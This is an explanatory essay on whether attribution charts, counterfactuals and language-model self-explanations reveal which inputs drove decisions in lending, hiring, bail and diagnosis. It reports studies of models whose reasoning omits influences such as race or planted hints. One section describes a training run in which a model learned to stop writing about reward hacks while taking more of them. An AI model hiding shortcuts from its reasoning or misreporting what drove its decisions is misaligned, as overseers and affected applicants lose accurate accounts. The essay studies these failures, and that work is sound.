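Correlated inputs cause problems for feature attribution even in simple models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For two such inputs, which one ranks higher is as random as a coin flip. The proof includes 305 theorems that a computer checked step by step in the language Lean. If a bank retrained its model, "job" and "payslip" might swap places on the chart while applicants' scores hardly changed. An officer who had learned the old ranking would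 have to unlearn it for no benefit.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over a collection of models. This makes the ranking steadier, but the chart then describes the whole collection, and the officer wants to know about the one model that scored her applicant. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make standard attribution fail on very simple functions, and proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. As a group, the job and the payslip get 0.5 under both versions of the Shapley value and for both of the bank's models. Grouping therefore removes the disagreement, but it gives no value for the payslip alone.

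Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: decide exactly what one wants to know, then query the model repeatedly. A counterfactual test for the employed applicant with an existing loan would have revealed the missing ten points immediately.

### Do people learn which inputs count?

Data scientists build models, so they should find attributions easier to read than most operators do. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input that people can read directly.

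The researchers altered some of the data to reproduce problems that data scientists face in their work, then asked about the affected inputs. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem in the data | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Education included twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Working hours sorted into arbitrary bands | 3 |
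| Federal workers recorded under three different names | 1 |

Of these examples, the altered ages most resemble a bad input in an operator's work. They made the model predict high incomes for people recorded as 38, and the charts showed a spike at that age. One participant saw the spike, admitted not knowing why it was there, and decided that it "makes sense". The duplicated education input creates the same problem as the job and the payslip. The credit is split between two inputs, so each looks less important than education is.

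On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The study had no group working without the tools, so it can't show how many of these problems data scientists would have found unaided. It does show that experienced people can see evidence of a bad input and explain it away.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same model. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names to make the least important inputs appear the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and few wrote down any suspicions of the data, the model or the tool. Many must have come away with a false idea of which inputs mattered most. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a related result by Eiband and colleagues, in which explanations containing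 no information about the AI produced about as much trust as real ones.

Only 5.6% of those surveyed could accurately describe what the scores on a chart for a single case measured, and more than half did not understand them at all. Respondents commonly mistook the scores for the model's predictions. The GAM charts were easier to read than the SHAP charts, but the researchers couldn't apply both tools to the same model, so part of the difference could come from the models.

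People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found a similar contrast when they observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. Novices used these tools out of curiosity, while experts used them more cautiously and with efficiency in mind. Most loan officers and call screeners would be novices by this standard, but they know their own cases much better than Kaur's participants knew the census data, and that might help them spot an odd input.

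Ordinary people can learn something about a model's inputs from attributions. In the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people who saw attributions often noticed without prompting that a model used gender. But gender has an obvious name and a well-known connection to discrimination. A loan officer would have less reason to question an input such as "months at current address".

### Do people get better at predicting the system?

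An operator's mental model has some practical use if it lets her predict how a score would change, even if she can't describe it. Kaur and colleagues summarise an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people found it easier to work out a model's predictions when it had few inputs, but were no more willing to follow it. Showing people the model's inner workings could even make them follow it when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

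A *counterfactual explanation* seems better suited to the purpose than an attribution, because it states what would change the output. If x stands for the real inputs, f for the system and y′ for a different output, the explanation is the altered set of inputs x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where d measures how far apart two sets of inputs are. In other words, it is the smallest change that would have produced another result. The software finds it by rerunning the model, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

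In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed counterfactual explanations to eight sitting judges in two American states. The judges averaged 16.4 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age, the pending charge and seven measures of past contact with the courts, and a local table turns its scores into a recommendation. The researchers created realistic defendants from 500 anonymised cases in Iowa. For each defendant, they listed every change to a single risk factor that would have altered the recommendation.

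Each judge had a short tutorial and answered practice questions, such as what the model would recommend if a defendant had one fewer conviction. The judge then read a case, thought aloud, and decided whether to release the defendant before seeing the counterfactuals. Judges completed an average of 4.4 cases in sessions of about an hour.

At first, the judges mistook the counterfactuals for facts. When told that one more missed court date would have changed the recommendation, a judge would assume that the defendant's record had really changed. The explanation had created a false belief about the input's value. Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, reasoning that their job was to decide about the actual defendant. None of the explanations altered a decision, even after the researchers coached the judges in using them.

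Yacoby and colleagues had hoped judges would use the counterfactuals to see how sensitive the model was. For example, if one old felony changed the label from low-risk to high-risk, a judge might ask what the felony was and give the label less weight if the crime had not been violent. The researchers suspect that legal training kept judges from doing this. Judges often consider what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently in the case before them, but not what the defendant would deserve with a different past.

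The study included only eight judges, but their reactions were very consistent, and they were professionals using a tool they already knew. The order of the task may have contributed to the result, since people are often reluctant to revise a decision they have just announced. The nine risk factors were also on the page in front of the judges, so they had little to learn about which inputs counted. The study is therefore a poor test of whether counterfactuals correct false beliefs about inputs. It is better evidence that operators may not see why a fact about the model should matter to a decision about a person.

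### Do people decide better?

Schoeffer and colleagues tested whether seeing the inputs helps people catch a model's mistakes. They recruited 600 members of the public to read 14 short online biographies and say whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. One group saw only the recommendations. The other two groups also saw the words that had most influenced each recommendation, highlighted in a different colour for each occupation.

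The highlights came from two models. One used words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so every participant got the same recommendations. The AI was right about eight of the 14 biographies. Its six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

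| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 59.5% |
| Job-related words highlighted | 56.9% |
| Gendered words highlighted | 58.0% |

The differences could easily be due to chance. The AI alone would have scored 57%, so people improved very little on its score with or without the highlights, even though those who saw highlights took more than two minutes longer.

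The highlights did change what people believed and did. Participants who saw that the model relied on gendered words rated it as less fair, so they had evidently learned something about its inputs. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model than people who saw job-related words. But they overrode good recommendations as well as bad ones. If a participant changes "teacher" to "professor" for two women, and only one of them is a professor, she has corrected one mistake and made another. The overrides narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women by redistributing errors, and the total stayed about the same.

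People who saw job-related words made the opposite mistake. Because the words seemed legitimate, these participants tended to follow the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap between men and women widened. Their beliefs about the inputs were correct but should not have reassured them, because a model that uses no openly gendered words can still make gendered mistakes.

Schoeffer and colleagues chose many cases in which the AI was wrong. With a system that is right nine times out of ten, overriding it whenever an input looks suspicious would do more harm, since most of the overridden recommendations would be correct. The participants also saw only which words influenced the AI's recommendations, not how often each word led to a wrong one.

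Highlighting what had influenced an AI's prediction did little to help clinicians when the AI relied on irrelevant features of their patients. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI to set a baseline, then six with an AI's predictions, which were systematically biased in three cases. For 226 of the clinicians, the software also highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI.

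| What the clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations made the biased AI about two points less harmful, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Jabbour and colleagues therefore can't rule out that explanations undid more than half of the harm, though their best estimate is that most of it remained.

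The highlights pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They were obvious, but a doctor would still have had to interpret them. The software only marks a place on the image. The doctor has to realise that the AI is responding to thin bones, that thin bones are a proxy for age, and that age has pushed the diagnosis the wrong way. The trial measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show where clinicians went wrong. Some may never have looked closely at the highlights, and others may have noticed the bones and trusted the AI anyway.

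A newer experiment found no clear benefit from showing people how each input affects a prediction. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. Some saw curves showing how the model's forecast varied with temperature, time of day and four other inputs. Among the 180 who had to choose at the start whether to use the model, those who saw the curves were slightly more willing to use it, but the difference was not significant. Letting people adjust the forecasts had a clearer effect.

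Bohlen and colleagues studied reluctance to use algorithms. Every participant learned in advance that the model used the same six facts they could see, so there was no false belief about inputs to correct. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked working operators which inputs a system uses, shown them attributions, and asked again.

### Where attributions have exposed a bad input

The trials are consistent with a narrower defence of attribution, which is that a strange bar in the chart can prompt some people to investigate. Four of the 11 data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues found the altered ages, and one of those surveyed, who had only two months' experience of machine learning, objected to the jump between 35 and 39. Others asked why marital status should be the strongest predictor of income, and whether a bank ought to use such a model for loans. Those who missed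 the problems more often accepted the chart as an answer.

Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lai and Tan in which explanations greatly increased people's accuracy at spotting deception. But according to a review they also cite, most experiments have found no significant gain from explanations. Even when accuracy improves, it can be because people defer more to an AI that is usually right, without getting any better at telling when it is wrong.

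How useful an attribution is depends on who sees it and what that person can do next. A data scientist who sees a spike at 38 can open the records, find the filled-in ages and retrain the model. A doctor who sees a highlighted bone on a patient's X-ray has a few minutes to decide whether to follow the AI or ignore it. She can't tell from one image whether the AI always responds to bones or did so only this time. Before buying the system, her hospital could have examined the highlights on several hundred X-rays. If bones were repeatedly highlighted in patients over 80, the hospital's engineers could have masked the bones and rerun the model to see whether the diagnoses changed.

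## Asking a language model what it relied on

The hospital's engineers would have to mask bones and rerun a model to learn what its diagnoses depended on. A recruiter who uses a language model to screen CVs can ask it why it turned a candidate down and get a fluent answer. That answer could correct or create a false belief about the inputs, depending on whether it names the ones that changed the decision.

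### What a log can settle

A credit score has a fixed list of inputs, whereas all the text a language model receives is input. For a job application, that text includes the CV and probably the advertisement. The employer or vendor also adds instructions that the model receives with every case. The software may add retrieved documents, such as a hiring policy, and a memory, meaning notes it has kept from earlier sessions.

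A complete log of this text shows what the system received, which Allegheny's screeners could only guess at. Suppose a bank uses a language model to review loan files, and an applicant has emailed the bank to say that he lost his job. The loan officer can search the log for the email. If the log doesn't mention the job loss at all, she knows she has to take it into account herself. If the email is there, she knows the model received it, but the log doesn't show whether it affected the model's recommendation to approve the loan.

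An operator checking a scorecard with ten inputs has ten possible factors to consider. A loan file given to a language model can run to thousands of words, any of which might have affected the output. Disclosing the inputs also becomes less useful. A notice that "the model uses the CV" would be accurate but give a recruiter almost no information, because a CV contains a name, a college and a style of writing as well as qualifications.

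A language model's hiring decision may depend on text that isn't about the candidate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how language models decide whom to interview, using real CVs with the names varied to suggest a different race or gender. All the prompts included an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the task, the models treated the groups almost alike. When the prompts also included a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points.

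A recruiter who read the log would find both the candidate's name and the careers page, but she could not tell that adding the careers page had made the name matter. She might well suspect the phrases about diversity in the description, which came from Meta. Karvonen and Marks suspected them too, so they deleted those phrases and reran the test on three leading commercial models, but the gap stayed about the same size.

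Other parts of the instructions had effects just as hard to guess. When the commercial models had to answer only yes or no, Meta's description produced a racial gap of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, and came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

### Testing an explanation

A *self-report* is a language model's own statement of what its answer was based on. The recruiter gets one when she asks why the model rejected someone. Many models also produce *written reasoning*, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because it is part of the text the model uses to produce the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, where snippets planted in the reasoning of three models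 reliably changed their answers. An explanation written only after the answer can't have affected it.

The standard test of either kind of explanation is a counterfactual test with one extra step. If changing a detail changes the answer, the researcher checks whether the explanation mentions that detail. The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, found that the written reasoning of models trained to reason at length before answering did not always reflect what had influenced the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier work had found low rates of faithful reasoning in Claude and DeepSeek-R1, but nobody had compared a wide range of models that anyone can download.

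*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 language models. The researchers gave them misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which the hint influenced the answer. They then checked both the reasoning and the answer for an acknowledgement of the hint.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
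| In both | About 32% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read both the reasoning and the final answer would have found the hint in 88% of these cases, compared with about a third for someone who read only the final answer. How much a recruiter can learn therefore depends partly on whether the vendor shows her the full reasoning or just the closing explanation. But a planted hint is easier to recognise as an influence than a name or a college at the top of a CV, so the 88% is probably too optimistic for hiring.

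Hao and colleagues came closer to what the recruiter does by asking models to explain why their answers had changed. They collected 30,000 replies. When the planted snippet was extreme, more than 90% of the replies didn't disclose its influence and gave an unrelated explanation that sounded acceptable. The snippets were artificial and were planted in the model's reasoning rather than in the case file, so this figure shouldn't be read as the error rate for questions about a CV. But it does show that a model asked why its answer changed can confidently give a reason that had nothing to do with the change.

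Rates of unfaithful reasoning are much lower in tests that don't plant a hint in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports rates from 0.04% to 13%, depending on the model. These figures are compatible with those from the hint studies, which count only cases in which a known influence changed the answer. Most ordinary questions contain no comparable influence for a model to leave out. The hint studies are more relevant to an operator if her files contain similar influences, and the research on hiring and lending suggests that a fair number do.

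### Names, colleges and tone of voice

Karvonen and Marks also checked the models' written reasoning in the conditions where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had produced statistically significant gaps. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, and found no mention of race or gender.

They then looked at Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason, because earlier work had suggested that such models might more often state what influenced their decisions. In the scenario they chose, its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and for female candidates. Changing the demographic signal flipped the decision for 63 CVs, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

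Some of those 63 candidates were probably borderline, so many small changes of wording could have flipped the decision. The gap across all the CVs is stronger evidence that race and gender mattered than any single flip. The instructions against bias may also have made the models less likely to mention race at all. That wouldn't help the recruiter, since an employer would be foolish to leave such instructions out.

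A college can have the same effect as a name. The researchers took CVs without names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so the researchers used separate data to find the pattern associated with race in the models' internal calculations, then neutralised it. The gap shrank, usually to less than 2.5 points, which is good evidence that the college was working as a proxy for race.

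Suppose the model's explanation had listed such a candidate's "active involvement in a professional network" as a strength. The recruiter would have learned of a real input, since the line was in the CV and changed the decision, but she would still have been wrong about what the line contributed.

Karvonen and Marks knew which traits they wanted to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that nobody had thought of. They showed a language model a few sample cases and had it suggest factors that might sway a decision. For each factor, the software wrote two versions of every case, one that strengthened the factor and one that weakened it, and ran both through the model under test. If N is the number of cases, n₁ the number accepted only in the first version and n₂ the number accepted only in the second, the size of the effect is

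(n₁ − n₂) / N.

Cases with the same decision in both versions cancel out. The researchers called a factor unmentioned if its effect was statistically significant and it was cited in the reasoning for at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. In the loan tests, which used up to 2,500 synthetic applications, they found some influences that a loan officer would be unlikely to suspect.

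| Unmentioned factor that raised approvals | Models affected, out of 7 | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| A formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Belonging to a minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

One pair of applications had identical finances and differed only in a single sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning for the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but for the approval it reasoned that other signs of creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. An officer who saw only one of these explanations would correctly conclude that the model had considered debt, but would wrongly conclude that debt had decided the outcome.

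The effects are small. An effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications means about 92 extra approvals, and most decisions would be the same either way. Arcuschin and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because the method discards borderline findings. They also use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or not. A bank might defend a preference for clear English, but its loan officers would still need to know about it to avoid counting the same well-written letter twice in an applicant's favor.

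Every gender effect the researchers found favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. Hiring software has often been accused of the opposite, so a recruiter might add ten points to every woman's score to compensate for a presumed penalty. With one of these models, she would be increasing an existing advantage. But she couldn't rely on the models favouring women either, because the hiring test used only one job, software engineer, and the researchers warn that other differences between the paired versions may have affected the apparent direction of the effects.

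Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the seven models, mentioned demographic traits far more often than the others. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan cases, its reasoning sometimes dismissed a trait as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues counted such dismissals as mentions, and their method drops factors that a model mentions often, in many cases before testing whether they affect its decisions. The study therefore can't show how many of the dismissals were true. A loan officer who believed a false dismissal would be worse off than if the model hadn't mentioned the trait.

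Training a model to reason doesn't appear to stop it from leaving influences unmentioned. The researchers compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with a related model that was not. In loan decisions, both had the same number of unmentioned influences, though not the same ones. All seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and no published test of this kind appears to cover hiring or lending decisions by the strongest models of late 2026.

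### Models that could report their weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) got a more hopeful result in *Self-Interpretability* by asking models for numbers. They point out that studies in the tradition of Turpin and Chen test whether a model mentions the influences on its answer without being asked. Their own experiment tested whether a model can report those influences when asked about each one.

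They needed preferences that a model couldn't describe by common sense, so they made some up. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat. Each choice had two options that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and every attribute got a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision-maker picked the option with the higher total

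w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where each a is the option's value on an attribute and each w is the weight. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained two models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training examples never stated the weights.

To score the self-reports, the researchers first had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to find the weights that best accounted for those choices. These are the weights the models actually used, which were close to the intended ones but not identical. Separately, the researchers asked each model ten times how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice from which it could have inferred the answer, and averaged the replies. The score is the correlation between the reported and actual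 weights across all the attributes, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Whose weights, and when | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented preferences, reported by a model never trained on them | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Invented preferences, after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Invented preferences, after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
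| The model's own preferences, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out lucky guesses. For the third row, the researchers gave the models correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The last two rows matter most for practice because they concern 100 new kinds of decision for which nobody had planted preferences. Training in accurate reporting carried over to these decisions. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

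A correlation of 0.54 is well short of what a loan officer needs. Squaring it shows that the reports account for 29% of the variation in the real weights. After the training in reporting, GPT-4o's reports accounted for 55%. The score is also an average over hundreds of attributes, so she can't tell from it whether the model reported the one she asked about accurately. Correlation also ignores scale. If a model's real weights were 80, −60 and 10 and it reported 40, −30 and 5, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every reported weight was half its real size.

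Two features of Plunkett and colleagues' study help reconcile these results with the hiring studies. The researchers listed five attributes and asked for a weight on each, so their models never had to name an influence that wasn't on the list. Also, none of the attributes was something a developer would have trained a model not to use. A loan officer might therefore do better to ask "How much weight did you give to the tone of the letter?" than "Why did you refuse this loan?", but only if she already suspects the tone. Nobody seems to have tested whether specific questions like this get accurate answers about race or gender in hiring.

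### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Training can make reports more accurate, or less accurate if done wrong. Plunkett and colleagues note that many people consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their written reasoning, because this could reward deception. Google has since published an example. Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* when the company released the model in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the full account.

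A model takes a shortcut, also called a reward hack, when it earns credit for a task without doing it as intended. In one small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not writing about shortcuts, even when it took them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

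If the 26% means that the model took about a quarter more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

A vendor of hiring software could easily repeat the mistake made in this run, which didn't involve applicants. If customers complained that the model's reasoning sometimes referred to a candidate's race, and the vendor trained the model to stop mentioning race, the references might disappear while race still affected the decisions. A recruiter who read the reasoning before and after the training would think the vendor had fixed the problem.

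### What readers take from the reasoning

No published experiment appears to have asked operators which inputs a language model used, shown them its explanation, and asked again. The nearest evidence, on how well people follow written reasoning in general, is discouraging.

For *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. In each of 50 questions, participants saw one sentence of the reasoning and four earlier ones, and had to pick which earlier sentence's removal would have made the model write something different. The researchers had found the answers by deleting each earlier sentence in turn and having the model continue from there.

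Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. None of them got half of the questions right. Neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference. At least half of the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, but that answer was correct for only 40% of these.

One of the questions helps to explain why people did so badly. A problem about a runner states that each sprint is 60 metres, and the model's reasoning repeats this. A later sentence in the reasoning reads "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model still wrote that sentence when the earlier statement of the distance was missing, but wrote something else when the researchers deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A person would naturally guess that the sentence depends on the earlier statement of the distance.

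This task is harder and odder than working out which facts in a file mattered. Deleting a sentence may change only the order in which the model does the same calculations, and a reader who missed that would have misunderstood nothing important. Levy and colleagues also tested links between sentences, not beliefs about inputs. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that a recruiter can find, in a page of reasoning, the line that the rejection depended on.

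Readers may also stop checking an explanation once they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people reasoning about moral scenarios to which they had added omissions, contradictions and invented details. Participants tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with its outcome, whatever its flaws. A confident tone made them less likely to scrutinise it, though it hardly changed how much they said they trusted it. Karvonen and Marks found omissions in the hiring explanations too. A recruiter who already had doubts about a candidate would have little reason to wonder what the explanation for the rejection had left out.

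Explanations can be incomplete and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures their usefulness by how much they help someone predict what the model will do with slightly different questions:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

It concludes that self-explanations do help, but the predictors were other language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar comparison in which human users make predictions before and after reading the explanation.

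As with Popowski and colleagues' participants, better predictions wouldn't show that readers knew which inputs the model used. Suppose a lending model responds mainly to debt and slightly to the tone of the letter, but its explanations mention only debt. An officer who reads them will predict its decisions better, but she may become surer that tone plays no part. A study could test for that only by showing her pairs of applications that differ only in tone and asking how confident she is.

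### Checking an explanation by rerunning the case

Anyone who can rerun the model can check its explanations. If the explanation for a rejection is that the candidate lacks management experience, a recruiter can first add two years of it to a copy of the CV and run the case again. If the model still rejects the candidate, the added experience was not enough to change the decision, and the explanation was at best incomplete. If the model now accepts the candidate, the experience matters, but other things may matter too. To test for those, she can restore the original CV and change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the college.

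She should work from the log instead of resubmitting the CV through the usual screen. A new submission might retrieve different documents, or the memory might now contain a note about the first attempt. Either could change the answer, and she would think the college had caused the change.

Language models can also give different answers to the same text. Levy and colleagues avoided this by using a setting that removes the randomness, as Plunkett and colleagues did, but commercial hiring software may not offer it. Without it, she needs to run the unchanged case several times for comparison. If the model rejects the original CV in eight runs out of ten and the altered one in seven, she has learned very little. If it rejects the original in nine and the altered one in only one, the college almost certainly matters.

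Changing only one thing is harder in prose than in a database. Rewriting a letter in better English may also make the applicant's plans sound more sensible, and a new first name can suggest a different ethnicity as well as a different gender. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to screen for such side effects, which eliminated 42% of the factors they had planned to test.

Asking the model to review its own reasoning is quicker but less reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* includes a test in which models reread their own answers in a fresh session and looked for clearly illogical steps. Of 69 answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 in which people had confirmed an error, but it also flagged 40 others. This kind of review looks for bad logic, so it can miss an explanation that is logical but leaves out a candidate's college.

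A recruiter could review one CV without making a mistake and still miss the influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because these leave most decisions unchanged. The researchers used between 766 and 2,500 cases for each factor. They also tested their method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants and not mention this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and identified the direction correctly each time.

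The employer or the vendor would have to do testing on that scale, and repeat it whenever the model or its standing instructions changed. Testing also finds only the influences that someone, or some software, selects for testing. Self-reports can supply hypotheses to test, as Plunkett and colleagues suggest, and so can recruiters. A recruiter who notices that the model seems to rate candidates higher when they write formally may be wrong, but the vendor can check by varying the formality of the writing.
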